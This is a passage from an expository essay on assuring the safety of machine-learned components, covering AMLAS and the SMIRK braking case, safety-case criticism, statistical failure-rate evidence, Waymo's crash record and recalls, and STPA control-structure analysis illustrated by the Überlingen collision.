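The last requirement is stricter than the first. If the component had an independent 7% chance of missing a pedestrian in each image, it would miss two or more images in about 4% of sequences. To reduce that to 1%, it would have to miss no more than about 3.3% of single images. Performance over a sequence is also more relevant to safety than performance on a single image, because SMIRK processes ten images a second and, at its top permitted speed of 70 kilometres per hour, the car travels only about two metres between images.

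The limit on false positives could still allow frequent unnecessary braking. A traffic cone that stays on the collision course for four seconds appears in 40 images. If each image had a 0.1% chance of error and the errors were independent, the car would brake hard for the cone about 4% of the time. But the component would probably make the same mistake about a particular cone repeatedly or not at all, so the error rate per image is a poor guide to how often the car would brake unnecessarily.

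The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it was workable for SMIRK, first in a feasibility analysis and then in system tests, but they did not derive it from an acceptable rate of injuries. Under AMLAS, somebody should have decided what risk is acceptable before the first stage begins.

Stage 3 concerns the data, which must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network for detecting acute kidney failure: 93.6% of its training data came from men, although doctors would use it for both sexes. The SMIRK team generated its data in the simulator, with eight human figures in 616 scenarios each. The figures walk or run at 1 to 4 metres per second, cross the road at seven different angles or move along it, and start at distances of up to 100 metres. The team trained the network on three of them: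 a casually dressed man, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual. It reserved a child, a construction worker and a businesswoman for the final tests, so the network had to recognise people it had never seen. This is a more demanding test than mixing all eight figures at random, but the figures all come from the same simulator and are upright in the same clear daylight.

In stage 4 the developers train the network, test it on a separate set of images and record their choices in a log. Borg and colleagues learned that the formula for choosing among trained versions strongly affects safety, because it sets the trade-offs between different errors. They advise the whole team to agree on the formula.

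Stage 5 is verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement at least once, using data the developers haven't seen. The checks can include mathematical proofs, but Hawkins and colleagues share the doubts about proofs that cover only small pixel changes. They remark that a user who knows a label stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.06 learns little about how well the network will work in rain.

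In Stage 6, developers put the component into the complete system, test it there and log erroneous behaviour. For SMIRK, this system is the simulated car.

The method produced 34 documents or data sets for a car that drives on rural roads in clear daylight, without other traffic and with at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues claim that the evidence is sufficient for this operating domain. They also say that the simulator limits the value of the negative examples, which are objects the car should not brake for. SMIRK's negative examples were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and ignoring these is weak evidence that it would ignore a dog or a wheelie bin.

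### The driver as an assumption

SMIRK's monitor prevents braking if the camera image looks too unfamiliar, unlike a guard that brakes in uncertain cases. It contains an anomaly detector, which compares the image with the training data, and a set of simple rules, for example that pedestrians stay on the ground. Preventing braking in this way reduces ghost braking. But the monitor may also reject a real pedestrian who looks unlike the figures in the training data, such as somebody carrying a ladder, and the driver then has to brake.

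The SMIRK team relied on this when it rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can brake, and ghost braking as hardly controllable, because the driver can't stop it. The ratings make sense for a system that only assists the driver. But none of the 34 items is about how drivers behave, and SMIRK has no user interface, so the driver doesn't learn from the car that the monitor has just rejected an image, or that SMIRK wasn't designed for people sitting or lying on the road.

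AMLAS leaves such questions to the safety case for the whole system. Its top-level argument explicitly assumes that the requirements given to the component are right. Hawkins and colleagues do advise safety engineers to consider human oversight and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking) when setting those requirements. In cancer screening, for example, the accuracy the component needs depends on how closely a clinician checks its output.

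Suppose the component misses 2% of tumours and the engineers assume that clinicians will catch half of those. The screening service would then miss 1% of tumours. If clinicians have come to trust the component and catch only a tenth of those it misses, the service misses 1.8%, but the component still meets every requirement in its safety case.

### Extending the case to people and organisations

Habli and colleagues at York address part of this gap in the BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument, which puts AMLAS at the bottom of a larger structure. The next level is an argument about the whole system, which covers what happens inside and outside the operating domain and whether people rely on the AI too much or too little. The main claim of the ethical argument at the top is that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among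 everyone affected. A separate branch deals with general-purpose models, whose developers don't know what systems other people will build with them.

The wider scope includes hazards that a component's safety case would miss. Habli and colleagues describe how intensive care nurses give drugs by infusion. The written procedure requires a prescription first, but in an emergency a doctor may ask for the drug at once and write the prescription later. An AI system that required an electronic prescription before proceeding could delay urgent treatment even if it worked exactly as specified. Identifying this hazard requires studying how nurses work in practice.

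Another of their examples concerns a network that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. The network recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the clinicians who had treated the same patients. The hazard analysis led the researchers to add a penalty for large changes during training, which reduced the network's figure to 8%, still more than twice the clinicians'. The network's figures are for recommendations, and the number of patients who receive a dangerous dose depends on how doctors act on them.

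The BIG argument includes claims about users but gives much less detail on how to support them. A hospital could claim, for example, that its staff will override bad recommendations. Habli and colleagues point out that staff may not feel safe disagreeing with an AI system, so the hospital would need evidence from its own wards. They also acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and they call urgently for case studies of real AI systems.

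Users can also create hazards directly. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) studies cars that take instructions in ordinary language, where a passenger might tell the car to reverse while a pedestrian is behind it. The paper proposes one argument pattern to show that the car rejects dangerous instructions and another to show that it accepts safe ones. It applies both to SimLingo, a driving system that runs in a simulator, for situations such as intersections, overtaking and reversing. The patterns cover the car's response to an instruction, but not why the passenger gave it or what the passenger thought the car could see.

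### Arguing from a list of known problems

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, start their safety argument from a list of things that commonly go wrong with AI and try to show that each is absent, whereas AMLAS starts from what the component must do. Their case study comes from safe.trAIn, a German project on a driverless regional train, and concerns a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track.

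They work through three concerns and derive ten requirements, each of which the developers can answer with yes or no.

| Concern | How the developers would show that it is absent |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate labels | Follow quality guidelines, test the people who label the images, review a share of the labels, measure how much wrong labels harm the network, and search for wrong labels automatically |
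| Problems with synthetic data | Compare the network's performance, and the activity of its internal units, on real and artificial images |
| Lack of robustness | Justify leaving out deliberate attacks, test the network under each listed condition such as rain or dust on the lens, and search for unknown weaknesses |

Some of these checks are simple and useful. For example, a labeling guideline keeps one person from marking only the metal rails as track while another includes everything between them. To measure the harm from wrong labels, the developers train the network once with accurate labels and once with deliberately corrupted ones, then compare the two versions on the same accurately labeled test images.

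The study requires people to review "more than x%" of the labels, and leaves a team of safety, AI and railway experts to set $x$ and the other thresholds. That is defensible for a general method, but whether the train is judged safe enough depends on these values. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a threshold for a single component can give a false sense of confidence.

This could easily happen with their suggested performance measure, intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of pixels that both the network and the label mark as track by the number that at least one of them marks. If the camera sees straight, level track from 10 to 200 metres ahead, the part beyond 100 metres makes up less than 1% of the track's area in the image. A network that missed all of that part could still score above 0.99 out of 1, even though a train that needs 200 metres to stop depends on it.

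A list of concerns also covers only what somebody has thought of, so the study includes a search for unknown weaknesses. AMLAS has a similar problem with hazards, and a careful team could use both methods. Schnitzer and colleagues present their method as one part of a complete safety case and say that it doesn't estimate the probability of harm.

### Objections to safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticised the whole safety-case approach in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). A team that sets out to show that its system is safe will tend towards confirmation bias, noticing supporting evidence and explaining away the rest. She argues that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. SMIRK gives some reason for this worry, because the reviewers who formally inspected its requirements and data specification came from the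 same organisations that had built it.

Defenders reply that searching for defeaters means trying to show that the system is unsafe, and that an independent assessor can do this. This is a good answer when the assessor has enough time and access, and the power to refuse approval. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties check each case before approval, and that a registry keep the checked versions.

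Nobody knows how much confidence a finished safety case deserves. If SMIRK's case needed all 34 of its items to be sound, and each independently had a 99% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them were sound would be $0.99^{34}$, or about 71%. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since an error in one document need not make the car dangerous. Defenders of safety cases can also argue that invented probabilities would mislead an assessor more than a careful written judgement. But a regulator can't compare the case with a target such as $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour unless the case includes statistical evidence about failure rates.

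The third criticism is that writing the document can replace the work of making the system safe. A British military Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with everyone aboard, although it had a safety case. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. Habli and colleagues accept that safety cases can turn into a bureaucratic exercise, but they argue that the approach works when people treat it as a way of thinking about safety and keep the case up to date.

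That may be true, but it is difficult to test, because one can always blame a failure on the wrong attitude. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they work. Safety cases are also becoming harder to keep up to date. Lee and colleagues note that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may change without notice, so the system in use may no longer be the one the safety case describes.

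SMIRK's developers published its requirements, data and safety argument, so an outsider can see that the monitor sometimes prevents braking and that the driver gets no signal. Few commercial developers publish this much, and a regulator usually has to ask for it.

### What authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much they leave to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes an early EASA concept paper, limited to Level 1, as the agency's first usable guidance for safety-related machine learning. EASA's November 2025 proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics together. Its June 2026 concept paper adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by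 trial and error from rewards. AMLAS, by comparison, deals mainly with supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples before it enters service.

Including human factors matters because the FAA's guidance lets an applicant assume that the crew responds correctly to a clear warning. As automation advances, the safety argument must rely less on that assumption or support it much better. A proposal and a concept paper don't yet require an applicant to provide that support.

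Standards bodies are working on the same gap. In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles. At that time, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still jointly drafting ARP6983/ED-324, an aviation standard for developing machine-learned functions. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which connects AI with functional safety, the field of IEC 61508, was also still a draft.

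The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more explicit about users. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. The duty doesn't apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future rules for those sectors. Where the duty does apply directly, it isn't in force yet, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

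A provider could try to comply with Article 14 by adding a stop button to the system and a page about automation bias to the manual. To find out whether oversight is effective, somebody would have to measure how often people notice a wrong output and stop the system in time.

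## Statistical evidence from tests and operation

Developers can estimate a failure rate for a learned component by counting its failures, just as they could estimate one for human oversight by counting how often people catch a wrong output. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a statistical guarantee of this kind is the best anyone can realistically expect. The verification methods they reviewed in 2023 handled up to about 10,000 neurons, while industrial networks have millions. Verifiers have improved since then, but proofs still can't cover surroundings that nobody can fully describe. Failures are also so easy to find in a neural network that nobody can plausibly argue it may be free of faults, as an assessor can for conventional software. Bensalem and colleagues therefore accept that the network will sometimes fail and try to put an upper bound on how often.

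### What the failure probability depends on

The aim is to limit the probability $p$ of a wrong output on a random demand, with each error weighted by how often its input occurs in real use.

Suppose that 90% of the people on a railway line appear in clear weather, 9% in rain and 1% in fog. The network misses one in 10,000 in clear weather, one in 1,000 in rain and one in 20 in fog. Then

$$p = 0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.09 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.05 = 0.00068$$

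Fog accounts for 1% of the cases but almost three quarters of the failures. On another line, where 10% of the cases occur in fog and 81% in clear weather, the same network has a failure probability of about 0.0052, nearly eight times as high as on the first line. The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and the operational profile.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly from a sample, so the guarantee has the form

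$$P(p \le \epsilon) > 1 - \delta$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\delta = 0.05$, for example, the developers have more than 95% confidence that the network fails at most once in 1,000 cases.

### How long a system must run without failing

The simplest evidence is a run of trials without any failure. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Someone who has seen $n$ successes can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of $p$ that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The limit is where

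$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To support a limit of one failure in 1,000, developers need about 3,000 successes in a row. To support the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours, they need about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would take 340 years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

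Weaker targets also require many hours of failure-free operation. Braband and Schäbe cite a minimum of 3 million failure-free hours for a claim that a system has proved itself in use at SIL 1, and 300 million at SIL 4, and say that in their experience even these amounts are hard to accumulate. By the formula above, 300 million hours support a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, the loosest that SIL 4 allows.

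Two papers from 1993 made this a central problem for safety-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA examined testing and the statistical models that predict how reliability grows as programmers fix bugs. They concluded that neither could confirm the required failure rates in a practical amount of time.

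Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered an assessor who updates their beliefs as the evidence arrives. If the assessor starts with no preference among failure rates and sees $t$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $s$ hours without one is

$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the assessor should put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at 50%, and the chance of a billion at about one in a million. The system may still be reliable enough to run for a billion hours without failing, but the assessor can't learn that from 1,000 hours of tests.

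### Ways to need less evidence

An assessor may have good reasons for confidence before the tests begin, such as a simple design or a proof. Ordinary Bayesian statistics would ask for a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues introduced in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), asks for much less. In one version, the assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the failure rate is at most some very low value $a$. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit this statement. If the target rate is $b$, these put probability $\theta$ on a rate of exactly $a$ and the rest just above $b$. After $t$ hours without a failure, the confidence that the system meets its target is at least

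$$\frac{\theta e^{-at}}{\theta e^{-at} + (1-\theta)e^{-bt}}$$

If the target is $10^{-9}$ per hour and an assessor is already 90% sure that the rate is at most $10^{-10}$, reaching 95% confidence that the target is met takes about 830 million hours of testing instead of three billion. If the assessor starts out 95% sure, no tests are necessary, and if only 50% sure, the method requires slightly more hours than the simple formula. The amount of testing required therefore depends heavily on the initial judgement. That judgement may be reasonable for a short checking program with a proof, but it is hard to see what would justify it for a neural network.

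Another approach divides the operating domain into situations, each a combination of conditions such as rain at night. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) estimates a separate failure rate for each situation and weights the rates by how often each situation occurs. Engineers can then collect evidence for the situations that lack it, instead of waiting for conditions such as fog to occur in ordinary service. They can also reweight the estimates for a different railway line. This approach also assumes that the failure rate stays roughly constant within each situation.

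Herd and colleagues tried this on a network that detects people and vehicles in photographs from cars. Overall, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people (65%). It did equally well on clear days, but found only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. They measured the uncertainty for a single situation as $2/(n+2)$, where $n$ is the number of cases, which gives about 0.08 for those 22 cases and 0.0005 for the 4,242 on clear days. Their combined estimate for people across the situations had the same average as the simple overall figure but 21 times the uncertainty.

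In this test, the method revealed missing evidence but did not reduce the amount required. Even the larger uncertainty may be too small, because the calculation treats every person as a separate trial, although people in the same photograph share the same light and weather. The method also depends on recognising the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately assigned some clear-day results to foggy dawns, the estimate for fog became too favourable. Finer divisions make the assumption of a constant rate more believable, but ten conditions with two values each produce 1,024 situations, each needing its own evidence.

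Redundancy seems to offer the largest reduction in testing. If two detectors fail independently, 30,000 trials of each without a miss support a joint rate of about one miss in 100 million, which would take 300 million trials to show directly. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in a 1986 experiment that 27 programs written by different people from the same specification failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli added that testing for independence at such low failure rates is as infeasible as testing the whole system. There is even less reason to assume independence between two networks trained on similar photographs.

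### The safety record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis provide the most operating evidence about learned components that control a hazard. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes, whoever caused them, with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas.

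| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row amounts to about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance alone can't explain the gap, even with so few crashes. The 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99% if the benchmark is right.

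The same record is far too short to show that the cars meet aviation's target of one failure per billion hours. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles take about 14 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time rule out only rates above roughly six per ten million hours, which is several hundred times the target. The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people mainly because people crash often enough for the difference to show over that distance.

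Waymo employees did this analysis with methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which covers crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Until a rule change in June 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%. Of these crashes, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had covered about 50 million miles.

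| Type of crash | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Crashes with non-fatal injuries | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Running into the car ahead | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Crashes with cyclists | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall result is clear, but three crashes with cyclists are too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers around them. Teoh and colleagues also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles, which it chose to publish. Other companies publish no comparable figures, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates, and the record covers only Waymo.

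### Changed software and new roads

A trial of one version of a network is direct evidence only about that version. Waymo still combines the miles driven by all its software releases. It justifies this by saying that researchers commonly do the same with other vehicle safety systems, that recent miles dominate the total, and that dividing the miles into smaller groups would make the results less certain. It approves each release using a separate safety case and internal tests.

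Waymo's record with school buses shows why the combined figure isn't enough. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Austin's school district recorded 19 cases in late 2025 of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, once while a student was still in the road. Waymo updated its software by 17 November. In December, KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported the company's safety chief as saying that the update had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers". According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the violations federal regulators have found happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In November 2026 the regulators opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Waymo replied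 that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The company had little time to test its claim in service. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the cars drive two million miles a week. At that rate, they had driven about six million miles in the three weeks after the update, and only a small part of that can have been near stopped school buses. Crash rates had not revealed the problem either, because Waymo said that nobody had been injured, and dangerous behaviour can be missing from injury statistics until someone is hurt.

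New types of road change the operational profile. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, but its published comparison covers only surface streets. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that by June 2026, Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway construction zones at least 13 times, and the company recalled 3,871 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). In November California barred its cars from freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways throughout the country. Hundreds of millions of miles on city streets provide almost no evidence about closed freeway lanes, because the cars never encountered them there.

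Flooding exposed a similar gap. In April 2026 an empty Waymo car slowed for water on a 40 mph road but drove into it. Thousands of cars with the same software gather miles quickly, but they also share its defects. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports that regulators estimated the flooding defect to be present in all 3,791 recalled vehicles.

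Waymo has filed at least eight recalls, including two in November 2026. Regulators are also investigating a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from 17 to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed.

A fleet can crash less often than people and still do something dangerous that people seldom do, so recalls don't contradict the low crash rates. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. The institute's president, David Harkey, says in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars are safer "on a limited scale", but that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

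### Deaths and the choice of benchmark

Fatal crashes are so rare that the record provides little evidence about them. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in one about every 45 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a company would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles studied, but drivers with the average human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of the same result. Over 271 million miles, those drivers would be expected to have about six fatal crashes, so Waymo could show a significant improvement only if it had been involved in at most one. That comparison would also favour Waymo somewhat, since the human figure includes faster roads.

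Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to make a separate claim about deaths. It points to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it depends on how accurately the simulation represents what other people would have done.

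The size of the advantage over people also depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the dense areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and counted only crashes in police records. Both choices are defensible, though Waymo's should match its routes better. Comparing Waymo's current San Francisco rate with the lower benchmark would give a 47% reduction instead of 90%. But that understates the reduction, because it compares all of Waymo's reported injuries with only those that reached the police. Teoh and colleagues, who filtered out Waymo's minor cases, found a 76% reduction.

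Both benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this by arguing that its cars replace the driving that actually happens. Someone deciding whether to replace a sober professional driver would want a comparison with such drivers, but nobody records how many miles they drive. Insurance data allow a partial check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall across 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so the lack of such features in older cars explains little of the difference.

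Empty taxis explain more of Waymo's advantage in injury figures, since about half of its cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside to be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 28% of crashes involving driverless cars from all operators injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% for driverless cars with people inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is in its car, is as large as its reduction in injuries. This is a strong reply to the claim that empty cars explain the whole advantage, though they probably still make the injury figures look better.

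These crash rates also reflect the work of Waymo's remote staff, whom the cars can ask for information in difficult situations, so we can't tell from them how much the software and the staff each contribute. One of the November recalls followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked the officer from view. To prevent another such collision, engineers need to know what the car and the officer could each see, and when.

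## Modelling who receives which information

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who criticised safety cases, argues that many accidents with automated machines happen because the controller, which may be a person or a computer, has a wrong picture of what the machine and its surroundings are doing. This can cause an accident even when every part meets its specification. For example, a driverless car that loses sight of the police officer directing it may keep acting on out-of-date information, although its cameras and software work as intended.

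*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down so softly in a crosswind that the weight-on-wheels switches did not activate. The thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, therefore stayed locked, as they should in flight. The pilots assumed the reversers would open as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft accelerated and hit a highway embankment.

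Leveson and Thomas call a controller's picture of the system it controls a process model, or a mental model when the controller is a person. A computer's process model can also be wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The sensors registered the vibration as a touchdown, so the computer shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air.

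*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's ideas to AI. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process it controls, a way to observe that process, and a model of how it behaves. A person who supervises an AI system also needs a model of how the AI behaves. The driver of the train with the camera network therefore has to know what is on the track and when the network is likely to miss something there.

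Dobbe repeats Leveson's claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the previous twenty years to flawed requirements, not coding errors. If that is right, proving that code meets its requirements would have prevented few of them. But her 2012 claim is about conventional software. A learned component often gives wrong outputs even when the requirement is clear, so its reliability probably matters more than those accidents suggest.

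### How STPA works

Leveson's method for finding such problems before an accident is system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It has four steps.

In the first step, analysts decide which losses to prevent and which states of the whole system, called hazards, could lead to them. For the train, the loss is a death or injury, and one hazard is that the train is too close to a person to stop. Analysts then reverse the hazard to get a constraint, which is that the train must always be able to stop before it reaches anybody on the track. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming components at this stage, because a hazard such as "the camera fails" would draw attention away from accidents in which the camera works.

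The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Commands go down the diagram and feedback goes up. An arrow means only that a channel exists. The analysts don't assume that a message arrives, that it is true or that anybody obeys it. For the train, the arrows might carry the following:

| From | To | What passes | How it could mislead or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Network | 25 images a second | Low sun hides a track worker |
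| Network | Control system | "Person" or "clear" | "Clear" when somebody is there |
| Control system | Brakes | Brake command | Missing, late or released too soon |
| Train | Control system | Speed and brake pressure | A faulty sensor gives too low a speed |
| Control system | Driver | A lamp that shows whether detection is on, and an alarm when the brakes act | The lamp stays green in fog |
| Track | Driver | The view ahead | Fog, or the driver is looking elsewhere |
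| Driver | Control system | "Brake" or "cancel braking" | The driver cancels a correct brake command |
| Control centre | Driver | Speed limits and warnings of people at work on the line | The warning reaches only the previous driver |
| Driver | Control centre | Reports of false alarms and bad weather | Nobody reports them |

Analysts can find missing feedback by starting from each controller's responsibilities. Suppose the driver is responsible for braking whenever the network can't recognise people. The driver then has to know when the network has become unreliable, so the diagram needs an arrow for that information. If the lamp shows only that the system has power, that arrow is missing. The designers have given the driver a duty without the information needed to carry it out, and the analysts can see this before anyone builds the cab.

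The third step is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in some context. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not give it when it is needed. For example, the control system doesn't command braking when a person is ahead.
- The controller gives it when it causes a hazard. The driver cancels the braking while a person is on the track.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The brake command comes when the train is already inside its stopping distance.
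- It stops too soon or lasts too long. The control system releases the brakes because the network misses the person in one image.

The context must be the true state of the world, not the controller's model of it. Analysts must also list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists. For example, they must include a missing brake command even if the driver could brake instead. The safety analysis of SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system, rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver could brake.

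In the fourth step, analysts consider why each unsafe action might happen, including what the controller believes. The driver might cancel a correct brake command because the alarm doesn't indicate what the network has detected, and the last few alarms were false. Or the display might show the camera image three seconds late, when the driver has already pressed the button. Each scenario leads to a requirement, such as showing the detected person on the display within half a second of the alarm. Analysts also look for safe commands that have no effect, such as braking on wet leaves.

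Leveson and Thomas give an example of how this way of thinking can lead to a different solution. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, and the simulator didn't reproduce this. Without that feedback, the pilots pressed harder and longer than necessary. The best solution was to change the software, rather than the more obvious remedies of strengthening the pedals or training the pilots better.

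### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft, and both carried TCAS, which detects other aircraft and gives the pilots instructions to climb or descend when a collision is close. TCAS is conventional software, and no learned component was involved. The times in the table come from the official report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

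| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing crew report their TCAS descent by radio |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb faster |

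The Tupolev crew heard both instructions. When the copilot pointed out that TCAS said "climb", the instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The crew continued to descend while the Boeing was also descending.

According to the BFU, the controller could not have known about the TCAS instructions when he acted. The aircraft did not transmit them to the ground automatically, so he depended on the crews to report them. Under international procedures, controllers were not to interfere once a crew had reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but this rule was useful only if the report came in time. His radar screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision. The BFU considers it unlikely that he could still have found an instruction that would safely prevent the collision.

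The BFU concludes that his first instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. Two protections that might each have prevented the collision alone therefore sent both aircraft downwards. The shield and the checker in the simulated shunting yard interfered with each other in a similar way.

The controller also did not know that technicians' work on the radar system had disabled a visual warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. An audible warning sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room heard it. The technicians had also switched off the main telephone system, and nobody had told the neighbouring control centres.

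An automatic message from TCAS to the controller might not have prevented the collision. It would have reached him seven seconds before he repeated his instruction, and he might then have kept silent. But the Tupolev crew were already descending, and their operations manual treated the controller's instructions as more important than TCAS. According to the BFU, the immediate causes were that the controllers noticed the conflict too late and that the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS instruction. The BFU also names two systemic causes, the incomplete and partly contradictory rules for TCAS and the practice of leaving one controller on duty at night.

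A control structure diagram would have shown two arrows ending at the Tupolev crew, one from the controller and one from TCAS. An analyst could then have asked what the crew would do if the two conflicted, and whether the controller would find out. Those questions are obvious in hindsight, but an analyst might not have asked them in 2001.

### Lists and guarantees

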